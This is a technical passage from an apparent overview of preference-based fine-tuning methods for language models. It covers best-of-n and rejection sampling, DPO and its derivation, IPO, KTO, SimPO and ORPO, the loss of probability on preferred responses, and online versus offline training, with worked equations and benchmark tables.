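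BOND also works in rounds, and each round trains the model to match best-of-n sampling from a moving anchor policy instead of the original policy. Sessa and colleagues report that it outperformed other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks with Google's Gemma models. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also trains a model to imitate best-of-n, and reports high win rates with little change to aspects of the text that the reward did not target.

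DDO-RM keeps all the candidates instead of choosing one. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, multiply the policy's current probability for each candidate by an exponential function of its reward, rescale the results to add up to one, and train the policy towards them:

$$q_i \propto p_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

Here $p_i$ is the candidate's share of the current policy's probability, which the method computes from average token log-probabilities, and $\beta$ again controls the size of the change. This is the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, applied to a few candidates with the current policy as the reference. Unlike best-of-n, DDO-RM uses the size of the reward gaps, so it depends more on the reward model having the right scale.

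The evidence for DDO-RM is thin. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a model with 410 million parameters, using existing preference data with only two candidates per prompt. The trained model scored the preferred response above the rejected one in 56.0% of test pairs, compared with 52.4% for DPO and 50% for guessing. The researchers did not evaluate any text the models generated. They acknowledge that PPO with the same reward model would be the fairest comparison, but they have not yet run it.

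### The case for selection

Rejection sampling fine-tuning is attractive partly because its stages can run separately. A team can generate all the responses, then score them, then load the policy for training. By the earlier estimates, training then needs less than half as much memory as PPO. The training code is the same as for supervised fine-tuning, with no critic or advantage estimates.

The selected responses are also easier to inspect, because they form an ordinary dataset that people can read before training begins. If the reward model gives high scores to flattery or padding, reviewers may notice the pattern and remove those responses. In PPO, the responses change continually, and few people read them during training.

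Best-of-n only has to sample from a model, so it works even when the user has no access to the weights. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that when preferences change, a developer has to update only the reward model. The method has no training run that could become unstable, and the only setting specific to it is n.

### Gains that slow down

The improvement from each extra sample soon becomes small. Suppose we draw n responses from the reference policy, keep the best, and compare it with one more response from the same policy. All $n + 1$ responses come from the same distribution, so the best of them is among the first n with probability $n/(n+1)$. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't win more often than this when the reward model compares the responses.

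| n | Highest possible win rate over the reference | Upper bound on the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 |

Going from 1 sample to 4 can raise the win rate by as much as 30 percentage points, while going from 64 to 256 raises it by about one. Human judges may see much less improvement, because people disagree with one another and reward models make mistakes. In WebGPT, best-of-64 won only 68% of comparisons.

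Best-of-n also cannot practically move far from the reference, because each additional nat of divergence requires almost three times as many samples. Reaching the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues chose as a target for PPO would take about 60,000 responses to every question. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Under strong assumptions, best-of-n behaves like the KL-regularised optimum with a $\beta$ roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, which falls slowly as $n$ grows.

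Stopping at the first response whose score passes a threshold can save samples. If 40% of responses pass, this method takes 2.5 draws on average and wins 80% of comparisons with the reference, the same win rate as best-of-4. But it diverges further from the reference, by 0.92 nats compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues conclude that the threshold method is better for raising reward with a fixed amount of computation, and best-of-n for staying close to the reference.

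### What the rejected answers are worth

RAFT also discards most of the responses it generates. If it samples four per prompt and keeps the best, it trains on only one, whereas a policy gradient method could learn from all four.

When samples are fresh and rewards are 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, training on only the correct answers is equivalent to REINFORCE without a baseline, because wrong answers contribute nothing to the policy gradient. The remaining disagreement is about whether training should also make wrong answers less likely, which happens when their reward or advantage is negative.

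Xiong and colleagues tested this on mathematics, using a program to check the answers. They trained two models on problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions, drew four responses per problem for RAFT and GRPO, and tuned every method separately. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping to RAFT but still trains only on correct answers. Their REINFORCE gives wrong answers a reward of −1 and uses no baseline. Reinforce-Rej is the same method but drops problems whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

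| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not tested |

*Average accuracy in per cent on three mathematics benchmarks.*

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models and higher than PPO, so ignoring wrong answers reduced performance very little. Three of the researchers had also helped develop RAFT, so an independent replication would be useful.

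REINFORCE improved more when Xiong and colleagues removed problems on which every response was wrong than it did from any other single change. When every response gets a reward of −1, REINFORCE makes all of them less likely but has no correct response to learn from. GRPO gives every response in such a group an advantage of zero, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of its lead over REINFORCE to this.

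That explanation is incomplete. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives these groups an advantage of zero, yet adding only this step to REINFORCE did not increase the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation, the main remaining difference from GRPO, brought little benefit in a separate test. The experiments are stronger evidence for discarding problems with no correct sampled answers than for why GRPO works.

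The clip also mattered, since RAFT with probability ratios but no clip did worse than plain RAFT. Ahmadian and colleagues, by contrast, had found that switching off PPO's clip slightly improved the reward. Xiong and colleagues suggest that large ratios are rare but damaging.

### Loss of diversity

Training on wrong answers seems to help mainly by keeping the policy's outputs varied. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, RAFT++'s entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability, fell much more quickly than GRPO's. A policy that produces similar solutions each time has fewer chances to find a better one.

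Xiong and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the clip's upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets the probability of a promising token rise further in one round. Entropy then stayed more stable, and RAFT++ did better late in training. Raising the limit can therefore recover some of the lost diversity without training on wrong answers. Meta addressed the problem during sampling. It found that the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 responses from its RLHF-trained model was between 1.2 and 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more probable than they are at the normal setting of 1.

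These experiments may understate how useful rejected answers are in ordinary RLHF. In mathematics, a program can identify wrong answers, and RAFT keeps every correct one among the four responses. A reward model rarely gives two responses the same score, so RAFT usually keeps only one and discards others that may be nearly as good. This may partly explain why RLOO, which learns from every response, beat RAFT in Ahmadian and colleagues' preference experiments.

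## Training offline on a fixed set of preferences

PPO, RLOO and rejection sampling fine-tuning all need a reward model and fresh responses to score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer needs neither. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on existing preference pairs, using a loss much like the one used to train a reward model. It is still designed to optimise the same KL-regularised objective as PPO.

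### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the best possible policy for that objective, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, which one can rearrange, as before, to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

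$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This expresses the probability of a judge's choice through two policies, with no reward in it. The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$, and to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

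$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference.

The example with responses A, B and C confirms the algebra. With $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios of the optimal policy are as follows:

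| Response | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.027 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.973 | 2 |

The gap between the log-ratios of C and A is exactly 2, the same as the gap between their rewards. Each log-ratio is lower than its reward by $\log Z = \log 2.793 = 1.027$. Losing this constant does no harm, because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward.

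Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model can take this form after a shift that depends only on the prompt, so the substitution doesn't narrow the range of preferences the method can represent. DPO therefore still fits a reward model, but it does so by training the policy directly. DPO and RL on a separately trained reward model lead to the same optimum only under idealised conditions, including preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

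### What each update does

Write $\hat r$ for the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor in front sets how strongly. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5 for every pair. The factor falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected response's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower.

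Suppose again that the policy stores one adjustable number per response, and that a judge preferred C to A. One step with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.5 to C's number, subtracts 0.5 from A's and leaves B's unchanged. C's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.353 and A's falls from 0.5 to 0.325. B's also rises, from 0.3 to 0.322, although it wasn't in the pair, because the probabilities must add up to one.

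Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones without the weighting factor, and report that this could make the model degenerate. A rejected response can always become less probable, so without the factor, training keeps lowering its probability just as strongly after the model ranks the pair correctly.

### The first comparisons with PPO

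In the first of their three experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so the team could plot reward against divergence from the reference model. Over 22 training runs, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly.

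That last result must reflect how well PPO had been trained or tuned. No policy can get more reward than the optimum at a given divergence, and PPO with the true reward was trained towards that optimum. Ziegler and colleagues' PPO runs had also fallen short of the optimum on a similar task.

The second experiment trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. DPO's win rate also fell less at higher temperatures. On news articles, which neither method had used in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO won 26%.

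When people compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4, making the same comparison, preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its prompt asked for conciseness and 47% of the time with a simpler prompt. A lead of a few points in such tests is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. Ahmadian and colleagues later found PPO one point ahead of DPO on the same kind of summaries.

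The third experiment, on Anthropic's dialogues, had no usable PPO result. The team could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than a model without PPO training, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in. DPO matched or beat it with a tiny fraction of the computation per answer. The experiments established that DPO was a serious alternative for models of up to 6 billion parameters, even with almost no tuning of $\beta$, but not that it was better than a well-tuned PPO.

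### Replacing two stages or only PPO

If people labelled the preference pairs, DPO replaces both the reward model and PPO, and the developer samples nothing during training. DPO replaces only PPO if a reward model labelled the pairs, so the pipeline still has all three stages.

| Method | Who labels the training pairs or responses? | Separate reward model | Samples during training |
|---|---|---|---|
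| PPO | A reward model | Yes | Yes |
| DPO on human pairs | People | No | No |
| DPO on pairs labelled by a reward model | A reward model | Yes | Not necessarily |

In both cases, training needs less memory than PPO. By the earlier estimates for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the policy and the reference take about 124 GB, half of PPO's total. Because the dataset never changes, a developer can also compute the reference's log-probabilities once and store them, so that the reference needn't stay in memory during training. *SimPO* (2024) notes that this isn't standard practice.

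Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, tested both arrangements side by side. Their method, from Google, does not estimate the probability of a judge's choice. It requires only that the preferred response be more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

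With $\delta = 1$, the first term is zero once the preferred response is 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one, and the pair then no longer affects training through that term. The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on a target response. It keeps the policy near its starting point without a reference model in memory.

The "direct" variant trains on human preference pairs. In the "sample-rank" variant, the starting model generates eight summaries of each post, and a learned model sorts them into pairs. This model is either a reward model, which scores one summary at a time, or a ranking model, which compares two summaries and picks the better one. The ranking model matched human preferences on 73.2% of held-out comparisons and the reward model on 71.3%.

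| Training of a 770-million-parameter model | Win rate over human-written summaries | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Further fine-tuning on preferred summaries | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of 8 | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF on human pairs | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF on pairs from the reward model | 82.4% | 38.4 |
| SLiC-HF on pairs from the ranking model | 86.2% | 38.0 |

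Human pairs seem to have worked as well as pairs from the reward model. But the ranking model decided these win rates, which favours the variant trained on its choices. The direct variant had no learned judge in its loss, but Zhao and colleagues still used the ranking model to pick when to stop training, because the summaries kept getting longer. They suspect that the human pairs caused this because other models had written the summaries in them.

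Human raters also compared the sample-rank variants with a 6-billion-parameter PPO summariser that OpenAI had trained earlier. They preferred SLiC-HF 66% of the time when it used the ranking model and 56% when it used the reward model, but only the first lead was statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were a little longer than PPO's, and the two methods did about equally well among summaries of similar length. SLiC-HF's policy was much smaller than OpenAI's, but its ranking and reward models had 11 billion parameters.

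### When preferences are nearly certain

DPO's loss on a pair never reaches zero, and widening the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards always lowers it. The gap therefore keeps growing unless conflicting labels or the end of training stop it. If every judge prefers one response to the other, the Bradley-Terry model can match that probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty has no effect on that choice.

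People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small group of labellers will often agree by chance. If 80% of people would prefer one response in a pair and three people label it, all three choose that response about half the time. With only one label per pair, the recorded preference always looks certain.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models would run into the same trouble in principle, but in practice developers regularise them, so they underfit the data and give finite scores. PPO weighs those scores against the KL penalty. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although stopping training early has a similar effect. In Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the response that the classifier scored higher was preferred in every pair, and DPO still had the best balance of reward and divergence, which suggests that the danger isn't immediate.

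The proposed fix, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds that a judge prefers a response to a typical alternative, so raising that probability from 98% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. IPO maximises the probability itself, so a percentage point counts the same everywhere. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the KL penalty always retains some influence.

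The loss for a pair is simple. Let $h$ be the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. IPO asks that $h$ be $1/\beta$ when the pair stands in its preferred order and that $-h$ be 0 when it stands in reverse. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from a constant,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5 nats, and the loss rises again if the gap grows beyond that. The target shrinks if the labels conflict, falling to 3 nats when four judges in five agree.

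*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's loss can be zero while the policy still makes the rejected response more probable than the preferred one, if the reference favours the rejected response by more than the fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$. With a target of 5 nats and a reference that favours the rejected response by 6, the rejected response ends up 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one. This happens because the KL penalty ties the policy to the reference, and a strong enough preference in the reference can outweigh the label, though the result is easy to mistake for a failure to learn.

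### Learning from single labels

DPO and IPO need two responses to the same prompt, but many products collect simpler feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for such labels, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, named after the psychologists behind prospect theory. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before.

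KTO applies this to the log-ratio of a single response, $r = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with $z_0$ as the reference point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big]$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. If the policy raises the probability of a good response but also raises that of many others, $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly improves. Measuring the divergence properly would require samples from the policy, so the method approximates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt and averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs.

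To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these and tested it on knowledge questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | ORPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
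| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 57.1 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 36.5 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 29.5 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 52.6 | 49.9 |

KTO kept most of its lead when it was trained on only one response from each pair, so the lead doesn't come from hidden pairing in the data. In another test, KTO still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the team discarded 90% of the good examples. The advantage is less clear in open-ended answers. With Mistral-7B trained on the OpenAssistant dataset, the model's answers beat the dataset's in 60.0% of GPT-4's comparisons after DPO and 63.1% after KTO with one response per prompt, and the margins of error overlap. KTO's developers ran all these tests. They also found that changing KTO's settings could lower the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5.

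The developers' best explanation for why weaker labels do better is that KTO is less affected by errors in the data. DPO updates the model most strongly on the pairs it gets most badly wrong, where the weighting factor approaches 1. KTO's updates are strongest when a response is near the reference point and weaken in both directions. At a distance of 4 from the reference point, measured after multiplying by $\beta$, the weight is about 7% of its maximum. A response labelled good that has an extremely low log-ratio may be mislabelled, and it has little effect on KTO's updates. The drawback is that difficult but correct examples can also have little effect.

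The KTO paper's second argument concerns disagreement among judges. Suppose 60% of judges prefer one response, 40% prefer another, and the reference model makes the minority's choice twice as probable as the majority's. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal DPO policy still gives the minority's choice the higher probability, whereas KTO's updates favour the majority's. But the optimum of the objective that DPO shares with PPO also favours the minority's choice here, so the criticism is of that objective and would apply to PPO too.

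### Doing without the reference policy

DPO's implicit reward compares the policy's probability for a response with the reference model's, but the policy generates text from its own probabilities alone. Of two responses, the one with the higher implicit reward can therefore be the less probable, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that this happens often with DPO.

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, removes the reference from the loss. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$:

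$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred response should lead. Averaging matters because long responses have low total probabilities. Suppose a preferred response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and a rejected one has 40 tokens with an average of −0.8. The totals are −50 and −32, so the rejected response is far more probable overall, although the policy is more confident per token in the preferred one. SimPO compares the averages. With $\beta = 10$, which worked well for some of its developers' models, the preferred response leads by $10 \times 0.3 = 3$.

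*SimPO* reports better results than existing methods across its training setups, and reports that the gains don't come from longer answers. But its loss has no term keeping the policy close to its starting point, so how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate, the margin and the length of training. Unlike DPO, SimPO therefore no longer optimises the KL-regularised objective.

*ORPO* (2024) merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Its loss sums two terms, one that trains the model to imitate the preferred response and one that raises the odds of that response relative to those of the rejected one. (Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4.) A pretrained model then needs only one round of training and no reference model. Two versions of Mistral-7B trained this way won 11.3% and 12.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a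 test of answers to general instructions, and did better than larger instruction-following models.

ORPO did worse than plain supervised fine-tuning on three of the four tests in Ethayarajh and colleagues' comparison. But they applied it to a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, a step ORPO is designed to include in its own training. They also found that KTO without a reference policy beat ORPO but did worse than ordinary KTO, which suggests that keeping the reference policy still helps when there is enough memory for it.

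### Offline training with explicit rewards

Offline training doesn't have to use pairs. If a reward model has scored a fixed set of responses, the policy can learn from the scores. Reward-weighted regression, which comes from robot control, is supervised fine-tuning in which each response counts in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. When the responses come from the reference policy, this weighting turns them into a sample from the optimal policy:

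$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \log \pi(y)\big] = Z\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\log \pi(y)\big]$$

Imitating that sample perfectly would reproduce $\pi^*$. In the example, C would count 7.4 times as much as A. When $\beta$ is small, however, one or two responses receive nearly all the weight, and the method then resembles rejection sampling fine-tuning on very little data.

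Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) belongs to the same family as DQN. It learns from the scored dataset to predict how much reward will follow each possible next token, so it can assign credit within a response. During generation, the model multiplies each token's ordinary probability by an exponential function of that token's predicted advantage, so ILQL's additional networks must run too.

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a version of PPO on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. It matched DPO on six of seven models but fell clearly behind on the largest, a Llama model with 30 billion parameters, and it was sensitive to its settings. The result still makes it harder to argue that DPO works because it derives exactly the right reward, since two constants did nearly as well on most models.

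### When preferred responses become less likely

The main objection to direct preference methods is that a preferred response can become less likely during training. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that DPO and IPO control the ratio between the two probabilities, but neither loss keeps each probability close to its value under the reference model.

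Suppose all the data in the running example compare C with A. The following two policies then have the same DPO loss, because the gap between C and A is 2 nats in both.

| Policy | A | B | C | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| Optimal | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.027 |
| Same loss as the optimal policy | 0.051 | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.475 |

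In the last row, C is less probable than it was before training, and most of the probability has moved to B, which no judge compared with anything. This policy scores worse on the shared objective than the untrained one. Adding pairs that include B would fix the problem here, but no dataset can cover every response a language model might write.

A policy that stored a separate number for each response would not drift this way after a single comparison, since each step would raise the preferred response's probability. In a neural network, however, responses share weights. If training could adjust only how flattering the policy is, and a mildly flattering answer beat a very flattering one, training could widen the gap between them only by reducing flattery, which would make both less probable than a plain answer. If the three answers start out equally probable, a reduction that opens a gap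 of 1 nat between the two flattering answers lowers the preferred answer's probability from 0.33 to 0.24 and raises the plain answer's to 0.67.

Earlier training can add to the effect. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before applying DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue. Those responses then have little room to become more probable, so most of the remaining improvement in the loss must come from making the rejected ones less probable.

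Ethayarajh and colleagues report that when the learning rate is too high, the implicit rewards for good and bad responses both decline, meaning the policy gives both less probability than the reference model did. Ideally, they write, only the rewards for bad responses should decline, though those for good responses may stay flat if the reference model has already learned from them. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the problem likelihood displacement and attribute it to the limits of offline data.

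A preferred response should sometimes lose probability. B is better than A, so it would be the preferred response if the two were paired, but the optimal policy lowers B's probability slightly because C is better still. At $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy nearly halves B's probability, to 0.163. The preferred response in a dataset may likewise be only the better of two mediocre answers. A developer who sees preferred responses losing probability therefore needs to find out which responses are gaining it, and the DPO loss doesn't show this.

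The most direct fix is to add a loss term that raises the probability of the good response regardless of the bad one, as SLiC-HF and ORPO do. This limits the fall in that probability, but it also pulls the policy towards imitating the dataset, which is undesirable if the policy could already do better. Lower learning rates and fewer passes over the data keep the policy closer to the reference overall. IPO's finite target removes the incentive to keep widening the gap between the two responses, but it doesn't determine whether the gap comes from raising the good response's probability or lowering the bad one's. SimPO has the same weakness because its loss also depends only on a difference between the two responses' scores, and it has no reference to limit the drift. KTO evaluates each response separately, which should help, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the probabilities of good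 and bad responses still both fell when the learning rate was too high.

### Is DPO reinforcement learning?

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as "RL-free". One reason for the description is that the policy generates no text during training and receives no reward. It learns to classify which of two existing texts a judge preferred. But DPO's loss is derived from the objective of maximising reward under a KL penalty, which is a standard reinforcement learning problem. Learning from a fixed record of past behaviour is also an established branch of reinforcement learning, so the lack of fresh samples doesn't by itself make DPO RL-free.

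In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) place PPO and DPO in one framework. They arrange methods by what the loss has to match: the optimal policy, the rewards, the differences between rewards, or only the probabilities of preferences. Each successive target requires less knowledge of the reward, with PPO at the start of the list and DPO at the end. One practical consequence, described in the general overview *Reinforcement Learning*, is that DPO can learn only from preferences, whereas policy-gradient methods can use any reward, including the result of an automatic check. A developer can turn checked answers into pairs, as Xiong and colleagues did for mathematics, but the pairs record only which answer was better.

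Whether DPO counts as RLHF depends on how broadly the term is used. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) uses it broadly, referring to "offline methods for RLHF such as DPO", and Su and colleagues also list DPO among RLHF algorithms. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the term more narrowly and treat "RLHF and DPO" as two methods.

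## Whether the policy must learn from its own fresh answers

Comparisons between PPO and DPO usually change two things at once. PPO uses fresh responses and a separate reward model, while DPO uses existing responses and an implicit reward. If one method performs better, either difference could be the cause.

Researchers can separate the two because the DPO loss works on any labelled pair of responses, including one the policy has just written. The main variants of DPO differ in how often the model that writes the responses receives the policy's latest weights.

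| Variant | When the response writer gets the policy's new weights |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Never |
| Iterative DPO | After each pass through a large set of prompts |
| Semi-online DPO | After a fixed number of updates, such as 10 or 100 |
| Online DPO | After every update |

A reward model usually picks the better response in each new pair. Guo and colleagues (2024) instead used another language model, a method they call online AI feedback.

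Training on fresh responses doesn't require fresh human labels. PPO with a frozen reward model generates new responses for every batch, but the human comparisons used to train the reward model may be months old and may concern text from a quite different policy.

### Fresh labels

Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of label age separately. Their agents always learned from their own current behaviour, and the reward model normally kept learning from comparisons of the agent's latest clips. In the test, the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, and this worked poorly. In the video game Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies repeated the same sequence of moves endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, probably because the early clips showed too little skilled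 play. A program with access to the game's real score made all the comparisons, so careless labelling was not the cause.

Ziegler and colleagues ran a similar test with human labellers and language models. They trained one summarisation policy using 60,000 labels on the original model's summaries. The other used the same number, but labellers kept comparing summaries from the current policy, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Labellers preferred the second policy on Reddit posts 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table, which also gives 65% for news articles. Fresh labels made no real difference on the two style tasks, where the policy only had to continue a story cheerfully or vividly. Labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 50% and 52% of the time on those tasks.

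The summarisation result is weaker than it looks, because each policy came from a single training run and runs varied a lot. In the same table, the policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60% of comparisons on Reddit posts, which is hard to explain except as noise. Still, the pattern across tasks makes sense. The style policies needed only about 5,000 labels and stayed within about 10 nats of the original model, so the reward model had to score less text that was unlike its training data.

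Collecting fresh labels during training also caused practical problems. The labelling, the reward model and the policy all had to run together, and a bug in one stopped the others. Bad labellers were often caught only after the reward model had trained on their work. Ziegler and colleagues think this is partly why they failed to notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences. They recommended a compromise in which people label a batch of responses, the policy trains against a fixed reward model, and people then label a batch from the new policy. Meta followed much the same plan for Llama 2, collecting labels in weekly batches.

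### Why fresh responses could help without fresh labels

Fresh responses are less obviously helpful when the human labels stay the same. In most reinforcement learning, an agent that tries something new finds out its true reward. In RLHF, it finds out only what the reward model predicts, and the reward model learned from the same comparisons that DPO could have used directly. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that online methods therefore aren't guaranteed to do better. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) put the puzzle in terms of information theory, noting that passing data through a learned model can't add information to it.

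One answer is that offline methods need data with much wider coverage than online methods do. Song and colleagues (2024) are the best-known proponents of this view. A dataset covers a policy if it contains the responses that the policy is likely to write.

To see why, suppose the rewards for a prompt lie between 0 and $R$. The total $Z$ in the formula for the optimal policy is then at least 1, so

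$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R/\beta}$$

With $R = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, no response can become more than 7.4 times as probable as under the reference policy. A response that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts stays extremely rare, even if the reward model wrongly gives it the top score. Data that cover the reference policy's responses therefore also cover those of the policies that the objective favours.

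The DPO loss has the same optimum in theory, but on a finite dataset the policy can drift towards a response outside the data without changing the loss, as it did towards B in the earlier example. An online method detects the drift because a response that becomes common soon appears in the samples, where it receives a score and a KL penalty.

The bound gives almost no protection at InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, where a reward range of 2 puts the limit at $e^{100}$. Protection then comes mainly from scoring the samples, so it depends on how accurately the reward model scores unfamiliar text.

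### An answer that appears nowhere in the data

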